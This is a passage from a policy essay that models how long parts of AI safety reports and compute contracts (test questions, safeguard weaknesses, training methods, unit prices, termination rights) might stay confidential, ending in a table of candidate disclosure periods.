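If the benefit is larger from the start and lasts at least as long as the harm, the developer should publish at once. If the harm is larger from the start and fades no faster than the benefit (h₀ > b₀ and a ≥ c), the benefit never catches up, so no release date works and someone must review the passage periodically in case the facts have changed. If the benefit is larger at first but fades faster than the harm, the choice depends on which is larger in total over the years.

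Nobody can take back a published passage, so releasing it too early is usually a worse mistake than releasing it too late. Suppose a developer expects a training method to age quickly and publishes it after 24 months, but it ages slowly. The harm of publication then exceeds the benefit for four more years. Over all later months, the total net loss is more than twice that of the opposite mistake, waiting 72 months to publish a method that aged quickly. If both half-lives are equally likely, the best single release date is at about 50 months. Using the average half-life of nine months would give 43, so uncertainty alone justifies some extra delay.

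Uncertainty also makes review more valuable. In the same example, a review after 24 months that revealed the true half-life would produce nearly twice the net benefit of the best fixed date. Reviewers cost money and make mistakes, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

The model doesn't account for harm that ends suddenly, as when a patch removes it overnight. It also leaves out how people are affected by knowing in advance that outsiders will read their words. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this effect is real, which may be a reason to choose a somewhat shorter period than the formula gives.

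### How fast AI information ages

The best available clue to how quickly the harm from disclosure declines is how long other developers take to catch up. Once they have a similar ability, they gain less from learning how the leader achieved it. Open-weight models are a useful comparison because anyone can download them and use their abilities.

For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind.

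The gap is a little wider for hacking. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found a similar gap.

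These gaps probably understate how long a secret stays useful. They start at public release, but developers have their best models earlier. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Rivals can also match a score without learning the leader's method, for example by training on the leading model's answers, so the method could still help them improve after they catch up.

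Small groups of attackers lag by more than the headline figures. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, but that estimate compares models that customers reach over the internet. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below, a larger gap than four months. Someone who must run a model privately on modest equipment may therefore benefit from a published secret for longer than a well-funded company would. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the study as partly advocacy.

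A half-life of 6 to 12 months for harm is a reasonable guess from these figures. It could get shorter, since METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If both half-lives in the top row of the table fell by half, the best release date would move from 24 months to 12.

Some information also becomes less useful quickly. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. A report on one model can therefore describe an outdated system within months. Estimates of the pace of progress also change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model put the company's speed-up at about 1.7 times, and that this rose to about 1.9 once METR included newer internal models.

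Computing equipment ages more slowly than models do. Nvidia releases a new or improved generation of AI chips about once a year, but buyers keep using the old ones. In 2025 Amazon cut the useful life it assumes for some of its servers in its accounts from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Prices for using AI have fallen much faster. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that output of GPT-4's quality cost $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs $0.40 now, which means the price halved about every six months. Better software and competition between developers explain part of the fall, so the rent for a given chip has probably dropped more slowly. Twelve months therefore seems a fairer estimate of how long a contract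 price takes to lose half its sensitivity.

Contracts last much longer than either. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon runs to April 2036, and some of its other commitments run to 2045. As long as a contract can influence the company's decisions, the public has a reason to know what it requires. The price example therefore gives the benefit of disclosure a half-life of five years.

### Published proposals for delayed release

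Very few published proposals specify when withheld AI safety information should be released, and the Frontier Model Forum's appears to be the only one that includes a time period. Its March 2025 brief gives 12 months as an example but includes no calculation to support it.

The most developed procedure sets no fixed time limit. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a "delayed release" level at which researchers immediately disclose that they are withholding material and why, then release it once the risk has fallen. A committee with at least one independent reviewer would sign a form for each restriction. The form must state who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether partial release would be safe, and a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. Omitting any of these would be grounds for refusing the restriction.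 A public log would show the reconsideration date and the committee members' names, and anyone could object if the secrecy continued past that date. At least half of the committee hearing the objection must be new to the case.

Navaie's scheme is for research papers, where an author and a journal can agree on such terms. A company under commercial pressure would have more reason to choose a distant date, and the proposal sets no maximum. Navaie also makes a useful comparison with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial plans and data on side effects. Navaie wants AI researchers to do the equivalent.

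Publication helps only if somebody uses the material. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was small enough that the true share could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result suggests that the benefit of publishing may start lower than advocates of openness assume.

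Another approach is to discourage secrecy instead of limiting how long it lasts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a large AI research conference ask authors who can't safely publish their evidence to show it to a qualified confidential panel. If they can't do that either, the conference could still accept the paper, but with a visible label and a narrower claim. If the same approach were applied to a company's risk report, a conclusion would count for less when no outsider had read the evidence for it. Developers would have a reason to release more, and nobody would have to predict how long information will stay sensitive, but the withheld text could stay secret forever.

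Proposals for outside evaluators focus on regular reporting. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a narrow right for the developer to redact. Its recommendations set no expiry date for the redactions. It also suggests cooling-off periods, which stop an evaluator's staff from moving straight to a competitor. The length of such periods is indirect evidence of how long companies think a secret matters. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had kept some departing British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. Employment law limits these periods, however, so Google may have wanted longer than a year.

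### Parts of a safety report

**Headline results** should normally come out immediately. These are the overall risk rating, the scores on the main tests and whether the model crossed a danger threshold. They are of little use to an attacker and matter most while people are deciding whether to use or release the model. If they lose half their value every three months, roughly as often as a leading developer replaces its models, even a quarterly report can arrive after half that value is gone. Time should be counted from when staff begin using the model internally, because some of the risks begin then.

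The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for a headline result that would itself confirm a new biological threat or a weakness that people could exploit. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum suggests publishing little more than the overall level of risk. Withholding the details is sensible, but a developer should not be able to use this exception to delay disclosing that the model crossed the threshold.

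**Test methods** can be partly public from the start. The Forum would publish the type of test, the expertise of any human participants, how evaluators analysed the results and at least one sample question with dangerous details removed. It would share in-depth methods only with trusted experts. The remaining test questions should stay private until evaluators retire the test.

But developers can choose when to retire a test, and might keep an embarrassing one officially in use to delay disclosure. A maximum confidentiality period prevents this. If the harm from disclosure starts at four times the benefit, and the harm halves every 6 months while the benefit halves every 24, the formula gives 16 months, so 18 months would be a reasonable maximum. Evaluators who still need the questions could ask for an extension.

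**Weaknesses in safeguards** stay dangerous until engineers fix them, and a date chosen in advance could fall before then. Confidentiality should therefore end shortly after the fix, once customers have had time to install it, as software researchers already arrange. The timing should also depend on whether other companies' models have the same weakness, because a trick that fools one model often works on another.

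Some weaknesses will never meet that condition, because a developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, calls the resulting danger "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". For these weaknesses, the Forum's 12 months works better as a date for reviewing confidentiality than for ending it. By then a newer open model may have replaced the old one and made the weakness irrelevant, or most users may still be running the old model.

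**Training methods** are the most disputed category. The model's two examples give release dates four years apart, only because one assumes the harm from disclosure halves every 6 months and the other every 12. Anthropic's argument that the details would hand others a roadmap favours the 12-month assumption, while the short lag of open-weight models favours the 6-month one.

GPT-4 offers a rough test of a 24-month limit. OpenAI released it in March 2023 but kept its size, data and training method secret, citing competition and safety. Sixteen months later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which by Raschka's measure matched a proprietary model only 71 days old. Under a 24-month limit, GPT-4's details would have become public in March 2025, when anybody could already download a model as good. Publishing them then seems unlikely to have done serious harm. But GPT-4 did little to speed up AI research,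 and a method that lets AI improve itself might stay valuable for longer.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, sort technical information by who already knows it. They think most leading American and Chinese companies already understand the general measures of AI progress, so publishing them would change little. They would withhold some details of recent breakthroughs, particularly where foreign companies lack similar knowledge. They note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and they want companies to resume publishing such details voluntarily, without a legal duty to do so. A compromise would be a 24-month confidentiality term, which could be extended only for methods that rivals demonstrably still lack, up to a final limit of six years.

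**Biological threat details** are a case where no release date works. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous may remain useful to an attacker for decades, but their value for judging one model falls as people stop using that model. The harm can even grow as technology improves. In the early 1990s, scientists published the complete genome of the smallpox virus, when nobody could build such a large virus from its sequence. A reviewer in 1995 could easily have decided that the sequence was safe. In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a close relative, from DNA it had ordered by mail.

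Only text that would help somebody do harm should stay secret without a release date, and specialists should review it perhaps every five years. The public can still learn that the developer ran the test, how the model compared with human experts and what protection followed. If the category were broader, a developer could hide an awkward result in the biology chapter indefinitely.

### Terms of a compute contract

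The **existence of a contract and the names of the parties** seldom need much protection after signing. The Open Contracting Partnership treats even subcontractors' names as sensitive only in exceptional cases. It notes that Nike, Timberland and Puma once called their supplier lists commercially sensitive, then published them without commercial harm. A short delay is fair if the developer is still buying land or negotiating with a second supplier for the same site. Six months should be enough for most such deals, and publication should come sooner if officials are about to vote on the project.

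Companies should publish the **total commitment** from the start, listing guaranteed minimums separately from optional amounts, because the minimums make it expensive to slow down. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that quarterly forecasts to shareholders add to the pressure not to slow down. Anthropic's filing shows that a company can publish such a total without revealing every contract behind it.

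**Capacity** is harder, because publishing it can reveal the price. In an invented example, a customer pays $12 billion to use 100,000 chips for five years. The chips would run for about 4.4 billion hours in total, so the price is about $2.74 an hour for each chip. Anyone who knows two of the three figures (payment, number of chips and hourly price) can work out the third, so keeping one confidential for longer achieves nothing if the other two are published earlier.

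Company-wide totals avoid most of this problem. A developer could publish its total capacity every quarter, and each contract's capacity only when the price no longer has to stay confidential. Once construction begins, a large site is only partly secret, because outsiders such as Epoch AI can estimate its size from satellite images and building permits. According to The Indian Express, METR was also confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is right, rivals would learn less from Anthropic's capacity figures than from its training methods. Regulators should get the dates of future deliveries early, before the public does.

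The model gives 15 months for the **unit price**. The Open Contracting Partnership would allow no delay because it does not regard unit prices in public contracts as commercially sensitive, although it does protect detailed cost breakdowns, profit margins and negotiated figures such as yearly price increases. But large-scale computing, like Danish concrete, has few sellers, so a delay of 15 months, slightly more than one chip generation, seems safer.

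The 15-month period for prices should run from signing. If it ran from the last delivery, the price in a contract that ends in 2036 would stay secret until 2037. Suppliers could object that a long contract sets prices for future years, but a buyer negotiating in 2030 would learn little from a price that two companies agreed in 2026 for equipment they expected to be standard by then. If the parties renegotiate a price, the new price would have its own 15-month period, and the old one would still be published on the original date.

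**Site security** details, such as guards' schedules, the layout of locked rooms and the controls on servers, help a thief for as long as valuable model weights are in the building. The public mainly needs to know whether the protection works, and an independent inspector can report that without describing the locks. The details can become public when the developer leaves the site, unless it uses the same design elsewhere. Until then, their confidentiality should be reviewed every three years.

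**Termination rights** are among the most useful terms to the public and the least dangerous to publish. They show whether a developer could stop buying capacity if its models became unsafe, and whether a supplier could cut it off. The Open Contracting Partnership considers damages clauses and payment arrangements open to disclosure, though not every negotiated amount. The right to leave, the notice period and the conditions should therefore be published when the contract is signed. A negotiated exit fee could stay secret for as long as the unit price does.

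### Fixed terms, trigger events and long terms with review

Transparency advocates have the strongest case for short fixed terms. The Open Contracting Partnership argues that most commercially sensitive information doesn't stay sensitive forever, and a fixed term would release documents without anyone having to request them. A short term also makes the text public while the people responsible are still in their jobs. Developers might accept a short term if it applied equally to all of them, since the most open company would then lose nothing to its more secretive rivals. Fist and colleagues judge any new policy partly by whether it avoids putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. The weakness of a short term is that foreign companies outside the rule could read what others publish without publishing anything themselves.

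Trigger events suit developers better than fixed dates. A company that fixes a flaw quickly can publish quickly, and it never has to release instructions for an attack that still works. Security officials have the same reason to favour trigger events. They can also encourage developers to fix flaws, because a developer that wants credit for openness has to fix the problem first. But a company that controls the event can delay it, so advocates of openness have good reason to insist on a final date, or at least on an outside review when that date arrives.

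Security officials can make the best argument for long confidentiality terms with scheduled review. They may know that a hostile group is close to a dangerous ability but be unable to say so publicly. Facts that look harmless separately can also be dangerous when combined, and an official who releases something too early can't take it back. Developers can add that nobody in 2026 knows which of today's methods will matter most when AI does more of its own research. For transparency advocates, scheduled review is at least better than redactions that nobody has to reconsider.

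This argument supports protecting particular passages rather than whole documents. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the US government must keep some details of its AI tests secret to avoid helping cyberattackers. It sees no justification for hiding safer information, such as how the government defines the models its framework covers. Long confidentiality terms also depend on reviewers with the time and independence to say no, and government experience suggests that both are scarce.

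The table uses a fixed term for information that becomes less sensitive at a predictable rate, and a trigger where a single event removes most of the danger of disclosure. It reserves long confidentiality periods for the few details that may never become safe to release. These periods are starting points for discussion, since no one has yet tested any of them on AI documents.

| Part | Candidate period | Main reason | Main objection |
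|---|---|---|---|
| Headline safety results | None; publish when internal use begins | Their value fades within months | A result can itself point to a weakness |
| General test methods | None; publish with the results | Outsiders need them to judge the scores | Some methods cost a lot to develop |
| Private test questions | Until evaluators retire the test, 18 months at most unless extended | Published questions spoil a test still in use | Evaluators may need a good test for longer |
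| Unfixed safeguard weaknesses | 30 days after the fix; outside review at 12 months if there is none | The danger lasts until the fix | Copies of open-weight models may never get one |
| Training methods | 24 months, extendable to 6 years at most | Rivals usually catch up sooner | A breakthrough could speed up unsafe development |
| Biological threat details | No release date; review every 5 years | The danger can last for decades or grow | Secrecy may become permanent by habit |
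| Existence of a contract and parties | None; up to 6 months while related deals are open | Names reveal little to rivals | Landowners and suppliers may raise their prices |
| Total commitment | None; publish minimums and options separately | Shows the pressure to keep going | Rivals can estimate a developer's plans |
| Capacity | Company total every quarter; each contract after 15 months | Shows what a developer could train without exposing each price | Rivals can see how fast it is growing |
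| Unit price | 15 months from signing | New chips soon make the figure less useful | Suppliers may stop offering discounts |
| Site security | Until the developer leaves the site; review every 3 years | Details would help a thief | Secrecy can hide poor security |
| Termination rights | None; exit fees after 15 months | Shows whether a developer can stop | Other customers may demand the same terms |
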